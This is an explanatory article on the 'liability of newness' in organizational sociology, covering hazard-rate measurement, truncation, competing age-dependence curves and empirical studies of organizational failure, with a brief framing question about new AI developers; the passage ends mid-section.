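# The Liability of Newness: Do Young Organizations Fail More Often, and Are New AI Developers Less Safe?

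## What does "liability of newness" mean, and how is it measured?

The liability of newness is the claim that an organization's risk of failing is highest at its founding and falls as it ages. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe named the idea in 1965 in *Social Structure and Organizations* (reprinted in 2000), a chapter of James March's *Handbook of Organizations*. He thought a new organization was fragile because its members are still learning their roles, often among strangers, and because it must win customers who already deal with somebody else. Researchers have since tested the claim on labor unions, newspapers, semiconductor makers and many other kinds of organization, and still disagree about parts of it.

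In this literature, an organization fails when it ceases to exist, whether or not it has harmed anyone. An airline can go bankrupt without ever having hurt a passenger, and a trucking company with a bad crash record can stay in business for decades. Running out of money and releasing a dangerous system are likewise different events for an AI developer. Closure and harm may share some causes. A crew that is still working out how to do its job, for example, could plausibly lose customers and have accidents. But a firm can also close just because it has too few customers, so evidence about closures cannot settle whether new operators are less safe. Answering that question requires accident rates, such as accidents per mile driven or per flight.

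### The question Stinchcombe was asking

Stinchcombe's main subject was how the society outside organizations relates to the life inside them, not death rates. He defined an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously. This definition includes armies and political parties but excludes families, which serve many purposes at once, and a campaign committee for one candidate, which is short-lived. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Social Structure & Organizations*, divides his argument into three parts: how society shapes new organizations as they form, why organizations keep features of the period in which they formed, and how organizations in turn affect the divisions between social classes.

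Stinchcombe discusses the liability of newness in the first part. Yang and Aldrich (2017) note in *"The liability of newness" revisited* that he was first concerned with how social structure affects the rate at which people found new organizations, and that the fragility of young organizations was part of his answer. He called this fragility "a general rule", and researchers kept studying it after they had moved away from his original question. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, complains that later researchers read the passage narrowly, as a claim about age that they could test one organization at a time, and overlooked the role of the surrounding society.

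Most of that checking was done in organizational ecology, the study of how whole populations of organizations form, change and die out. Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out its program in 1977, borrowing models from population biology. Its main tenet, as Singh and Lumsden (1990) state it in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, is that organizations come under strong inertial pressure once they exist, so a population changes mostly through births and deaths. If a country's newspapers look different after fifty years, an ecologist would first guess that old papers closed and new ones opened, and then consider whether the old ones adapted. This view makes the death rate, and anything that changes it, central to the field.

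### The hazard rate and the survival function

Yang and Aldrich (2012), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, found that researchers have often confused two statistics that describe how organizations in a group fail over time. The survival function gives the share of the original group that is still alive at a given age. The hazard rate gives the probability that an organization that has survived so far will fail in the next short period.

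| Year | Alive at start | Deaths in the year | Hazard rate | Share of the original 100 alive at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 20.0% | 56% |
| 3 | 56 | 8 | 14.3% | 48% |
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 42 | 4 | 9.5% | 38% |

The hazard rate is the number of firms that die in a year divided by the number still operating at the start of that year, while the survival function gives the share of the original 100 firms that remain. By the fifth year the hazard has dropped by two-thirds, which is a textbook liability of newness, but 62 of the 100 firms are gone. If the hazard then stays at 8 percent a year, only 16 or 17 firms will remain after another ten years.

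In continuous time, let T be the age at which an organization dies, S(t) the probability that T exceeds t, and f(t) the density of deaths at age t. The hazard rate is h(t) = f(t) / S(t). It follows that S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the integral of the hazard from founding to age t. Any hazard above zero adds to H, so a declining hazard slows the fall in survival but does not stop it.

A falling number of deaths is much weaker evidence of a liability of newness than a falling hazard is. If the hazard were a constant 20 percent a year, a group of 100 firms would lose 20 in the first year, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third, because fewer were left. Popular statistics on business failure usually can't be used to distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6 percent of the American businesses founded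 in March 2019 were still operating in March 2024. A constant hazard of 12.4 percent a year would produce the same figure.

It takes a full series of yearly rates to show how the risk of closing changes with age. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), followed 569,419 workplaces that it counted as opening in March 1994. Dividing each year's closures by the number of workplaces still open gives a hazard, or yearly risk of closing, of 20.4 percent in the first year, 14.4 in the second, 8.6 in the fifth, 5.9 in the tenth and 4.1 in the twentieth. The risk fell to about a fifth of its starting level, but 82 percent of the workplaces had closed by 2017.

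The decline was interrupted between March 2008 and March 2009, in the middle of a recession, when the hazard rose from 5.2 to 6.3 percent. The hazard rose more sharply for mining, quarrying and oil and gas extraction workplaces born in 2013. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it fell from about 21 percent in their first year to 17 in the second, then jumped to 23 in the third, which ran from March 2015 to March 2016, during a slump in the price of oil. We can't tell from that cohort alone whether mines are most at risk at age three or whether the slump raised the hazard. Separating the effects of age and outside events requires cohorts founded in different years.

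### What counts as a death

Researchers have used the terms "exit", "failure", "death", "termination" and "quitting", often for the same event. Yang and Aldrich use "termination" to mean that the organization no longer exists, which still covers very different endings. In a dissolution, the owners close the organization, perhaps with every bill paid. Bankruptcy is a legal procedure for an organization that cannot pay its debts, and some firms survive it. In a merger, two organizations combine, and in an absorption, one becomes part of another.

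Mergers and absorptions are the hardest exits to classify, because a founder who sells at a high price has not failed in the ordinary sense, but a firm close to collapse may also be sold, for very little. A study that counts every disappearance as a death treats the two as the same. One alternative is to analyze sales as a separate kind of ending. Another is right-censoring, which records that the firm survived until the day of the sale and treats its fate after that as unknown. Statisticians also use right-censoring for firms still alive when a study ends. The method is reliable only if the firms that drop out were no closer to failing than those that stayed, which is hard to believe of a firm sold in a rescue merger.

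How much the definition of death matters depends on the population. Yang and Aldrich used the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics II, a survey that identified 1,214 Americans who were starting a business in 2005 and interviewed them every year. Of the 648 who had given up by the time of the analysis, only seven reported selling the venture. The share could be far higher among firms that attract large corporate buyers, and whether a sale counts as a death would then affect the result.

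The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counts a workplace as dead when it has had no employees in the last month of four consecutive quarters, so a ski lodge that closes every summer does not count as a death. The Bureau also tries to link records across changes of ownership so that it does not count a sale as a death. By this rule, 284,000 private workplaces died in the first quarter of 2025. The unit is the establishment, usually a single location, rather than the firm, so a supermarket chain that closes one branch adds a death even though the company is still trading. Rim's "companies" are also establishments.

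### When the clock starts

Measuring an organization's age requires choosing a starting point, and founding can take years. Singh and Lumsden note that ecologists usually count an organization as founded once it is operating or formally incorporated, not when someone first tries to organize it. According to its *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau measures a business's age from when it first reports having employees, and leaves out people who work for themselves. In their 2017 study, Yang and Aldrich start much earlier, at the founders' first practical step toward the business.

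These dates can be years apart. In the American survey, ventures that registered with a government agency did so at an average age of 18 months. The average was 27 months for those that joined a trade association and 62 months for those that obtained a listing with the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet. A researcher who uses the listing as the birth date therefore counts ventures as new when they are, on average, about five years old.

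Such a researcher also never sees the ventures that died before they could be listed. This is left truncation, in which organizations come under observation only after surviving a period at risk. A directory compiled at the end of the 100 imaginary firms' first year would list only 70 of them. If the researcher treated the listing date as the firms' founding date, their first-year hazard would appear to be 20 percent, and the 30 earliest deaths would not be counted.

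An analysis that uses true birth dates can still misstate the risk if it ignores when observation of each firm began. Suppose a researcher follows the original 100 firms from their first day, then adds the 70 survivors of a second, identical group at the end of their first year. Counting all 170 as at risk from birth gives a first-year hazard of 30 deaths in 170, or 18 percent. In the second year, 28 of the remaining 140 die, or 20 percent. The risk now seems to rise before it falls, although in both groups it fell from the start. The first-year figure is too low because it counts the 70 late additions as at risk during a year they had to survive to be included.

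The remedy is to count each firm only from the age at which researchers began observing it. In the example, this restores the first-year hazard to 30 in 100. When Yang and Aldrich applied the correction to the American survey, the estimated survival curve dropped steeply over the first 40 months, where the uncorrected curve had been nearly flat. Ignoring truncation also exaggerated the benefit of earning enough to cover expenses and the owners' salaries, which appeared to cut the hazard by 86 percent before the correction and 77 percent after it. But the method requires each firm's true starting date, which registration records do not contain.

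Even the Bureau's figures for the 1994 cohort miss some early closures. The annual tables compare one March with the next, so a workplace that opens in May and closes for good in November never appears in them. Using the Bureau's quarterly records, Knaup found in *Characteristics of Survival* that 13 percent of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 had stopped operating within six months.

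### Three candidate curves

Age dependence is any systematic relation between an organization's age and its hazard rate. Ruef distinguishes three shapes for the plot of hazard rate against age. In the first, called the liability of newness, the hazard rate starts at its peak and declines with age.

In the second curve, called the liability of adolescence, the failure rate starts low, climbs to a peak and then declines. The usual explanation is that founders start with a stock of money and trust that keeps the organization going even if it is doing badly, and the risk of failure rises when that stock runs out. Both curves fall in the long run and differ only in the early months, where registration records are weakest. A peak in the data may therefore be real or, as in the example of the 170 firms, a product of truncation.

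In the third curve, the risk of failure rises with age, as two separate ideas predict. The liability of senescence is the risk that an organization decays from within as rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders accumulate. The liability of obsolescence is the risk that an organization stays the same while its environment changes. Ruef notes that in an environment that never changed, senescence would still raise the risk of failure over time, but obsolescence would not. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because researchers seldom have a measure of how fast the environment is changing.

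In *Arthur Stinchcombe's “liability of newness”*, Abatecola, Cafferata and Poggesi (2012) trace the liabilities of adolescence, aging and smallness back to Stinchcombe's chapter. The liability of smallness is the higher failure risk of small organizations, and it is easy to mistake for the liability of newness because most new organizations are small. In the 1994 cohort, the average workplace had 7.3 employees at the start, and the average survivor had 22.7 in 2017. A hazard that falls over those years could reflect age, size, or the early disappearance of workplaces that were never going to last.

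## Why would a new organization be fragile?

Stinchcombe gave four reasons why a new organization would be fragile: its members must learn their roles, somebody must first invent those roles and the rewards and penalties that go with them, much of the work depends on strangers, and the organization has no settled ties to customers, suppliers or authorities. More than half a century later, *New Venture Survival* (Soto-Simeone, Sirén and Antretter, 2020), a review of 205 studies, still starts from these reasons.

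All four are conditions that new organizations usually have and normally outgrow, so a researcher could in principle measure each one directly instead of using age as a substitute.

### Learning and inventing jobs

Stinchcombe wrote that new organizations "generally involve new roles, which have to be learned", and he thought this was especially true of new types of organization. In an established organization, people who have held a job can teach their successors the skills it requires, along with things no manual contains, such as whom to consult before a decision and what tends to go wrong. A nurse starting on a hospital ward that has been open for twenty years can ask a colleague on her first night which doctor to call about a confusing prescription. If the ward had opened that morning, her colleagues might not know, even if they were just as well trained.

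A new organization can rely on skills that people learned elsewhere or train people itself. Training takes money, and people make mistakes while they learn. How great this burden is depends on the line of work. Stinchcombe discusses the building trade in *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, an essay in his selected papers of 1986. The urban building trade took its present form in European cities before the industrial revolution, when guild-like organizations of craftsmen took over part of families' role in preparing people for an occupation. Most of the roles in a new building firm in such a city existed before the firm did, so it could hire a mason who already knew what masons do and where their work stops and the carpenter's begins.

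Members of a new organization may have to invent their jobs as well as learn them. A new branch of a restaurant chain gets its job descriptions from headquarters, so its staff only have to learn the jobs. The founders of an independent restaurant must also decide who orders the fish, who may refund a customer and how to divide the tips. Stinchcombe expected this process to take time and cause worry, quarrels and inefficient work. In his example, two colleagues each think the other is doing a task, so nobody does it. A new organization must also find out by trial and error what to reward. If a company pays its sales staff for every contract they sign, they may sign up customers who never pay, and the company will discover this only when the bills fall due.

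Ruef traces much of the danger to particular steps that founders take, such as writing a business plan, registering the organization and starting operations. Each step can reveal a fatal weakness. For example, a careful plan may show that the venture would lose money, or backers may leave if the authorities refuse to approve it. The disruption from a step fades with time, and what people learned from the step begins to help them.

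If Ruef is right, the risk depends on how much an organization has to set up. A trade association may work out of the offices of an organization it represents and do little else at first. Ruef cites a study by Howard Aldrich and colleagues in which age had only a small effect on trade associations' risk of disbanding. A technology startup has to raise large sums and announce a product, and its backers may withdraw at the first bad sign.

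### Strangers, customers and suppliers

Members of a new organization often meet for the first time when they start work. Stinchcombe argued that trust is more precarious among them than among people who have worked together for years. Suppose an importer opens a warehouse and hires a manager to look after the stock. If a crate goes missing, the importer can't tell whether the manager stole it or made a clerical error, and none of the staff has known the manager long enough to say. In Soto-Simeone and colleagues' summary of the problem, strangers may lack both common norms and an informal network for sharing information. The importer could instead hire a cousin she already trusts, but she would have far fewer candidates to choose from.

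Old organizations also have customers who know how to use their services. A hospital that has sent its blood samples to one laboratory for ten years has probably built its forms, courier times and software around that laboratory. A new laboratory may offer cheaper and faster tests and still not get the hospital's business, because the hospital would have to rearrange its own work to switch. Singh and Lumsden count failure to win business from incumbents, the organizations already established in an activity, among the key causes of death in new organizations. Stinchcombe concluded that the liability should therefore be larger where incumbents have stronger ties to their customers.

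Suppliers may make the new laboratory pay on delivery. If it buys $100,000 of chemicals a month, it then needs about $100,000 more in cash than a rival that has thirty days to pay. It may also need a license from the authorities before it can accept its first sample. The money, goodwill and connections it has at founding, called its endowment, can cover these costs for a time.

### Where the liability should be smaller

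Stinchcombe thought social conditions affected the size of the liability. A new organization suffers less where it can hire disciplined workers with general skills, because they can follow written instructions, keep records and deal with problems nobody has assigned to them. According to Soto-Simeone and colleagues, he proposed five broader conditions that influence the early death rate: literacy and advanced schooling, urbanization, a money economy, political revolution, and the density of social life. He did not regard the list as complete.

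Some of these conditions have fairly clear effects. Schools teach the general skills that a new employer has no time to teach. People in cities are used to dealing with strangers, and money lets a founder buy labor and materials from people who owe him no favors. A revolution can break the ties between old organizations and the people they served. According to Stinchcombe's essay, the building trade relied on several such conditions, including fairly dense settlement, workers who were free to move between employers, and legally enforceable contracts, all of which agrarian societies normally lack.

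These ideas are hard to test with the data that ecologists usually collect. In a study of one city over ten or fifteen years, literacy and contract law barely change, so researchers can't tell whether they matter. Comparing countries or centuries would supply the variation, but they also differ in many other ways that could affect how long organizations last.

### Reliability, accountability and inertia

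In a complementary explanation, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman argued that selection in modern societies favors reliable and accountable organizations, meaning that others die more often. A reliable organization delivers work of about the same quality each time, and on time. An accountable one can document how it spent its money and reconstruct how it reached a decision. These qualities matter in medical care, for example, because patients can rarely judge a treatment for themselves. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) mention a care provider's ability to show that its doctors kept to accepted treatments.

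Both qualities depend on routines, the settled, repeatable ways an organization does its work. Suppose that in a clinic a doctor writes each prescription on a standard form, a nurse checks the dose and a pharmacist signs. The patient should get the same drug whoever is on duty, and the form remains as a record. Hannan and Freeman would call the clinic's structure reproducible, because the same roles and procedures recur from day to day even when the people change. But the routine also makes the clinic resistant to change, a property called structural inertia. A new form would mean retraining doctors, nurses and pharmacists together.

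Their argument about age runs as follows:

1. Reliable and accountable organizations are less likely to die.
2. Reliability and accountability require a reproducible structure.
3. Structures become more reproducible with age, as members learn their roles and outsiders come to accept the organization and build up dealings with it.
4. A more reproducible structure is also more inert.

Hannan and Freeman concluded that as organizations age, their inertia increases and their death rate falls. All four of Stinchcombe's problems reappear in step 3, as problems that are supposed to go away with time.

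Hannan and Freeman accepted that old organizations can change, but they regarded changes to core features, unlike peripheral ones, as dangerous. The core features are an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. If an old clinic turns itself into a research institute, its staff must invent and learn new roles and find new supporters. Hannan and Freeman thought this would make the clinic fragile again, much as if it had just opened.

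### Does survival follow from routines?

The fall in the death rate does not follow from these four steps alone. Under step 2, a reproducible structure is necessary for reliable work but not sufficient. If the clinic's form lists the wrong dose, the staff may give every patient the wrong dose. An organization's routines can therefore become more settled without its work improving.

Organizations may not develop good routines with time, either. According to Singh and Lumsden, Glenn Carroll and Hannan argue that organizations founded amid intense competition have no resources to spare for formalizing their structures and routines, so those that survive remain weaker competitors at every age. If this is right, a ten-year-old organization founded amid intense competition could be less reliable than a five-year-old one that faced less competition at its founding.

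Inertia can also cause an organization to fail. In Kelly and Amburgey's account of the theory, routines make the structure reproducible, reproducibility creates inertia, and inertia discourages attempts to change the core. Such attempts would raise the risk of failure, so an old organization survives partly because it avoids them. This helps only until the liability of obsolescence outweighs the danger of changing.

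Whether an organization's risk of failure keeps falling with age can depend on how fast its environment changes. In a simple model, the hazard rate at age t, in years, is h(t) = 0.30 exp(−t/3) + ct. The first term is the risk from unsettled routines, which shrinks at the same pace in any environment. The second is the risk from obsolescence, where c measures how fast the environment is changing. If c is zero, the hazard falls steadily from 30 percent a year towards zero. If c is 0.01, the hazard falls to about 10 percent shortly before age seven and then climbs, reaching 15 percent at about age fifteen.

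Attempts to put the theory into formal logic have run into a similar problem. *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* (Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues, 1994) translated it into first-order logic, which lets one check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Hannan himself joined Péli and László Pólos to write *Back to inertia* (2000), which argues that parts of this translation did not reflect the original argument well. It proposes two alternatives, both of which yield the inertia theorem from weaker assumptions.

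The two versions interpret the accumulation of inertia differently. When Péli, Pólos and Hannan extended them to cover Stinchcombe's claim, even modest additions led to contrary conclusions about how death rates change with age. Both versions were faithful to the original text, so the theory as Hannan and Freeman worded it does not settle whether age protects an organization, and data are needed to answer that question.

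### Do organizations become harder to change?

The evidence that inertia grows with age is mixed. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of voluntary social service organizations by Singh, David Tucker and Agnes Meinhard. At first, every kind of change the researchers examined seemed to become more common as the organizations aged, the opposite of what Hannan and Freeman expected. But once they accounted for the time since the previous change, they found that changes to core features, such as an organization's sponsor, became rarer with age, while peripheral changes, such as a new chief executive, became more common.

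Findings from other industries are mixed. Among the studies in Singh and Lumsden's review, older American airlines made fewer core changes, and older health maintenance organizations took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. The rate of strategic change among day care centers rose and fell twice as they aged. Semiconductor companies moved further from their initial strategies as they got older, but this is weak evidence against inertia because a company that made one small change every year would also end up far from its original strategy.

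On balance, the findings suggest that organizations become more reluctant to change their core features as they age, at least in some industries. They don't show that this reluctance helps organizations survive. Showing that would require data on both changes and deaths.

### A test in Toronto

Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, studied voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. They examined whether young organizations die because they coordinate their work badly or because they lack legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outsiders as proper and dependable actors. Tucker, Singh and Meinhard (1990), in *Organizational Form, Population Dynamics, and Institutional Change*, counted 451 voluntary social service organizations founded in the metropolitan area between 1970 and 1982.

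Singh, Tucker and House used three indicators of legitimacy, which were a listing in a community directory, a charitable registration number, and the size of the board of directors at founding. All three significantly lowered the death rate. To examine coordination, they looked at changes within the organizations. Presumably, change upsets roles that people have already learned, so it should raise the death rate if poor coordination causes organizations to fail. Most kinds of change had no relation to the death rate, but a change of chief executive lowered it. They concluded that a lack of institutional support is one important reason for the liability of newness.

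Their evidence on legitimacy is the more direct of the two, but it has other possible explanations. A charitable registration number also brings in money, because donors can claim tax relief, and a large board may include wealthy or well-connected people. Competent staff are also probably quicker to complete a registration application, so having a number may partly reflect how well the organization already runs.

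This last objection applies less to changes in government policy, since they affect weak and strong organizations alike. Singh and Lumsden also describe a later study of the same kind of organization, in which Singh, Tucker and Meinhard found that favorable and unfavorable state programs influenced death rates independently of how many organizations had recently opened or closed. Government support itself therefore seems to affect survival, although policies act on old organizations as well as new ones.

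The test of coordination is weaker because Singh and colleagues recorded changes, which can't show whether the staff knew their jobs. A charity could keep the same structure and chief executive for years while two employees each assumed the other was doing the accounts. A board may even replace the chief executive because it has noticed such a problem.

Child care services in metropolitan Toronto between 1971 and 1987 were also less likely to fail if they had ties to established institutions, and this advantage grew as competition intensified. How much a tie helped depended on the characteristics of the service and the legitimacy of the tie. Such ties are closer than a directory listing to the stable relationships Stinchcombe described, because they connect a service to a particular partner. But institutions may have preferred to work with services that were already sound.

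### Measured causes and inferred ones

Researchers have measured outside ties and official recognition fairly directly, at least in Toronto, but they have not always measured legitimacy that way. Hannan argued that when a type of organization is new, growth in its numbers makes the type more acceptable and so lowers the death rate, until competition pushes the rate up again. Studies of this idea use the number of organizations as a stand-in for legitimacy. The sociologist Lynne Zucker objected that nobody had shown that the two were linked. Carroll and Hannan replied that other theorists treated legitimacy just as indirectly, and that they saw no need to observe it. Singh and Lumsden point out that in the semiconductor industry, the early growth in numbers might equally reflect companies learning and copying technical skills.

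Researchers have mostly had to use age as a stand-in for what happens inside organizations. Singh and Lumsden warn that age can reflect several things that change along with it, including competence and outside support. A falling death rate alone doesn't show whether members learned their jobs, came to trust one another or won more customers. Routines are a partial exception, because the survey of American founders followed ventures as they set up routines, and those that had done so were more likely to survive. None of the Toronto studies measured trust among members or the difficulty of inventing their roles, so the case for those two mechanisms still rests largely on Stinchcombe's reasoning.

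## Do young organizations fail more often?

In most populations that researchers have followed, young organizations close more often than older ones. Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner (2012) describe this in *Establishment exits in Germany* as a stylized fact, a pattern so regular that theories have to account for it. Researchers still disagree about the first months, when some have found a low risk of closure, and about old age, when the risk may rise again.

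### Unions, chipmakers and newspapers

In 1983 John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested Stinchcombe's claim on national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers, and found a liability of newness in all three. Unions depend on members' dues, chipmakers on keeping up with rapid technical change, and newspapers on readers and advertisers. Because the three differ so much, the result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one kind of organization.

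Age had a different effect on dissolution than on absorption through merger. A union that recruits nobody may dissolve within months, but other unions have little reason to absorb it. An organization usually needs members, readers or a useful product before anyone wants to take it over. Researchers who count both endings as deaths are therefore combining two rates that may change differently with age.

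Freeman, Carroll and Hannan also allowed for size, in effect comparing young and old organizations of similar size. They found that being small and being big each carried extra risks, but these did not explain the effect of age.

Much of the early research relied on the Gompertz model, in which the hazard at age t is h(t) = a·exp(bt). The hazard falls at every age if b is negative and rises at every age if b is positive. Researchers who use this model therefore can't find a liability of adolescence, in which the hazard rises for a while and then falls. A later analysis of American national unions between 1836 and 1985 compared the Gompertz model with several more flexible ones. It fitted less well than a number of them, but the unions' risk of disappearing still fell steadily with age, and the liability of newness was strong for disbanding, absorption and merger.

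### A honeymoon before the peak

Evidence from Munich suggested that the first months might be fairly safe. Brüderl and Schüßler's *Organizational Mortality* (1990) studied businesses registered with the city's Chamber of Commerce. Fackler and colleagues report that the hazard there peaked after about six to nine months on average, at about 1.8 percent of surviving businesses a month. Three later German studies also found this pattern, known as a liability of adolescence.

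In 1991 Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal used the word "honeymoon" for the period before a new organization runs out of the money and trust it started with. Suppose a bakery opens with $60,000 in the bank and loses $10,000 a month. It can pay its bills for six months even if its bread is bad. Goodwill can run out in a similar way, since a landlord who overlooks one late payment may not overlook the fourth. If they are right, the honeymoon should also last longer for organizations that start with more money or trust. The same bakery would last a year if it opened with $120,000.

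Some organizations seem to have a honeymoon of several years before their risk of failure peaks. Staber (1989), in *Age-dependence and Historical Effects on the Failure Rates of Worker Cooperatives*, studied cooperatives created in Atlantic Canada between 1940 and 1987. These worker-owned businesses were unlikely to fail in their early years and were most vulnerable in their fifth. Perhaps the members accepted low pay for a time rather than close their own workplace. The failure rate also varied with the cooperative's sector and with its founding period, which Staber connects partly with the business cycle.

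Annual data can hide a short honeymoon. Suppose 1 percent of firms close in each of their first six months, 3 percent in each of the next six, and 1 percent a month after that. The risk peaks in the second half of the first year. But a researcher who checks once a year will find that 22 percent of the firms closed in the first year and 11 percent of the rest in the second, which looks like a liability of newness. Fackler and colleagues make the same point about the Munich result, which would have looked like a steady decline in risk if the data had been annual.

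Of the new American establishments that Knaup followed from 1998, 13 percent had closed within six months and about 40 percent within two years. That is roughly 2.3 percent a month for the first six months and 2.1 percent a month for the next eighteen. These figures show no sign of a safer first half-year, although a six-month average could hide a lower rate in the first few weeks.

The statistical model matters too. *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, an article on new establishments in low-, moderate- and high-technology industries, tests for adolescence with a log-logistic model:

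h(t) = λp(λt)^(p−1) / (1 + (λt)^p)

Here t is age, and λ and p are positive numbers that the researcher estimates from the data. If p is 1 or less, the hazard falls from the start. If p is greater than 1, it rises from zero to a peak and then falls. According to *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, this rise and fall described the hazard fairly well in every industry, though the details differed a good deal.

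This is evidence for adolescence, since the model could have produced a falling curve instead. But the model has only two parameters, and when p is greater than 1 it sets the hazard at exactly zero on the first day. The true risk that day may have been only slightly below its peak. The model also cannot show a second rise in old age, because its hazard always ends in a decline.

### Starting the clock at conception

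Yang and Aldrich tried to settle the dispute by counting a business's age from its founders' first step rather than from registration. They used an American survey that screened 31,845 adults to find people who were starting a business. Interviewers returned to these people every year until 2011 and asked them the month in which each of 52 kinds of step had happened, from buying materials to earning the first revenue.

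Their 2017 analysis covers 1,030 ventures. It excludes ventures whose founders had done nothing more than have the idea, and ventures already more than five years old at the first interview. The ventures it covers were mostly tiny, with 1.73 owners on average and a median investment of about $700 in the first twelve months.

The hazard fell throughout, from 0.031 a month at the first step to 0.015 in the fortieth month. Yang and Aldrich also give 0.026 as the highest hazard, which cannot be right if the hazard started at 0.031 and only fell. The 0.031 figure also fits better with their remark that the rate at month 40 was about half the initial rate. Both figures are well above the Munich peak of 0.018.

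At a constant rate of 0.031 a month, about 31 percent of ventures would end within a year. By comparison, about 20 percent of new American workplaces with employees close in their first year. Much of the difference probably comes from ventures that end before they hire anyone.

About half of the 1,030 ventures ended during the study, but this understates the risk from conception. If the monthly hazard fell evenly from 0.031 to 0.015, about 60 percent of ventures would have ended by month 40. The survey's count is lower partly because interviewers could not find ventures that had already collapsed.

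Yang and Aldrich conclude that their sample shows a liability of newness, not of adolescence. This is the best evidence available for the period that begins with the founders' first step. The Munich result could still be right, because the two studies measure age from different events. If a venture registers 18 months after its founders' first step, a peak in its risk of failure six to nine months after registration would fall around the end of its second year of organizing. If other ventures register much sooner or later, their peaks would fall at different times and could easily disappear from the combined curve.

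Both findings could be true. Many ventures fail in the first months of organizing. Those that reach registration are a tougher group, and their founders, having just spent money and effort on registering, may be unlikely to give up the month after. The risk of failure could then rise for a while as the money runs out.

There are two further reasons for caution about the earliest months. Yang and Aldrich smoothed their curve by averaging the rates of neighboring months, which would flatten a brief lull. The honeymoon argument also predicts a long safe period only for organizations that start with a lot to use up, which founders who have put in $700 do not have. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether a venture that starts with several million dollars is safe for its first year or two. Yang and Aldrich warn that few of their ventures were high-technology businesses or well funded.

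### What founders did after they started

Ventures did not do measurably better if their owners had managed people before, had founded other businesses, had already worked together or lived in the same household, or had help from family and friends. Experience in the same industry did help. Five years of it was associated with a hazard about 10 percent lower, and ten years with a hazard about 20 percent lower.

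Early money also seemed to help, but the effect disappeared when Yang and Aldrich accounted for later money. An extra $1,000 invested after the first year was associated with a 25 percent lower hazard, and an extra $5,000 with a hazard only 30 percent lower.

The steps founders took along the way had larger effects. The table shows the reduction in hazard associated with each step, first when Yang and Aldrich tested it alongside similar steps, and then when they tested all the steps and later investment together. The second column is calculated from the coefficients they report.

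| Step | Lower hazard, with similar steps | Lower hazard, with everything included |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an agreement on ownership shares | 46% | 44% |
| Joining a trade association | 38% | 31% |
| Retaining an accountant | 32% | 28% |
| Retaining a lawyer | 30% | 25% |
| Registering with a government agency | 27% | 15% (not statistically significant) |
| Starting a business plan | 26% | 23% |

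A listing with Dun & Bradstreet had no significant effect. Ventures with an owner who worked on them at least 35 hours a week had a 25 percent lower hazard, but this effect faded once the analysis included the organizing steps. Yang and Aldrich infer that commitment helps because committed founders get more of the organizing done.

All these estimates control for whether the venture was earning more than it spent, which was itself associated with a 65 percent lower hazard. So the steps were not merely a sign that money was already coming in, but they could be a sign that the founders expected it to. Founders with a promising product and an interested buyer have more reason to call a lawyer than founders who are losing heart. Ventures chose whether to take these steps, so some of the apparent benefit probably reflects better prospects they already had.

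Even so, the results fit Stinchcombe's explanation better than they fit the idea that a venture's fate depends mainly on how much money it starts with. They also suggest that age partly reflects how much of the organizing is done. A two-year-old venture with no agreement between its owners and no accounts may be worse off than a six-month-old one that has both.

### Does the risk rise again in old age?

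By contrast, *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (1994), by Barron, West and Hannan, found that the risk of failing rose with age among credit unions in New York City from 1914 to 1990. Credit unions are financial cooperatives that belong to their depositors. A 1997 study of New York life insurance companies also found this pattern, which is called a liability of aging.

Barron, West and Hannan insisted on accounting for an organization's current size, rather than ignoring size or using its size at founding. This can reverse the apparent effect of age. In a hypothetical example, small credit unions fail at a rate of 20 percent a year when young and 24 percent when old, and large ones at 4 and 6 percent. The failure rate rises with age in both groups, but if 90 percent of the young credit unions are small and only 30 percent of the old ones are, the overall rate falls with age, from 18.4 to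 11.4 percent.

Fackler and colleagues describe a 1998 survey by Hannan and others of 18 studies that all controlled for an organization's current size. Only five found a liability of newness in Stinchcombe's sense, with the risk of failure falling steadily with age. Four found that the risk rose and then fell, and nine found that it rose.

A bank that wants to predict whether a typical new firm will survive should use the overall failure rate, because a typical new firm is small. To isolate the effect of age, a sociologist needs to compare firms of equal size.

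However, adjusting for current size can introduce its own error, because firms often shrink before they close. Fackler and colleagues cite research on new German firms that found slower job growth up to three years before closure. An old firm that has shrunk from fifty employees to five would then be compared with a new firm that has just hired its fifth. The old firm is more likely to close because it is declining, but researchers may attribute the risk to its age. This could partly explain some of the nine findings of rising risk.

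Barron, West and Hannan wrote that aging organizations "become less able to respond to new challenges", which points to a liability of obsolescence. *Firm age dynamics and causes of corporate bankruptcy* (Kücher, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) offers some support, based on the records of 459 small and medium-sized firms that went bankrupt in one Austrian state in 2012. The young and adolescent firms had failed mostly through internal shortcomings, while increased competition and economic slowdowns played a larger part in the failure of mature firms. An earlier study of 339 Canadian bankruptcies found much the same difference.

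These two studies included only firms that failed. They can show that old and young firms tend to fail for different reasons, but not which group fails more often.

### German and American official records

Fackler and colleagues used far more data than any single-industry study. Their sample was a random half of all West German workplaces outside the public sector with at least one employee covered by social security, from 1975 to 2006. Their main analysis contains about 13 million yearly observations.

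A change of owner can look like a closure in such records, because a workplace may get a new identification number when somebody buys it. The researchers therefore tracked the workers. If more than 80 percent of a vanished workplace's staff appeared together under another number, they assumed that it had survived in some form; otherwise, they counted a closure. This method does not work for workplaces with one to three employees, which made up 79 percent of the exits, so some of the recorded closures were probably only changes of owner.

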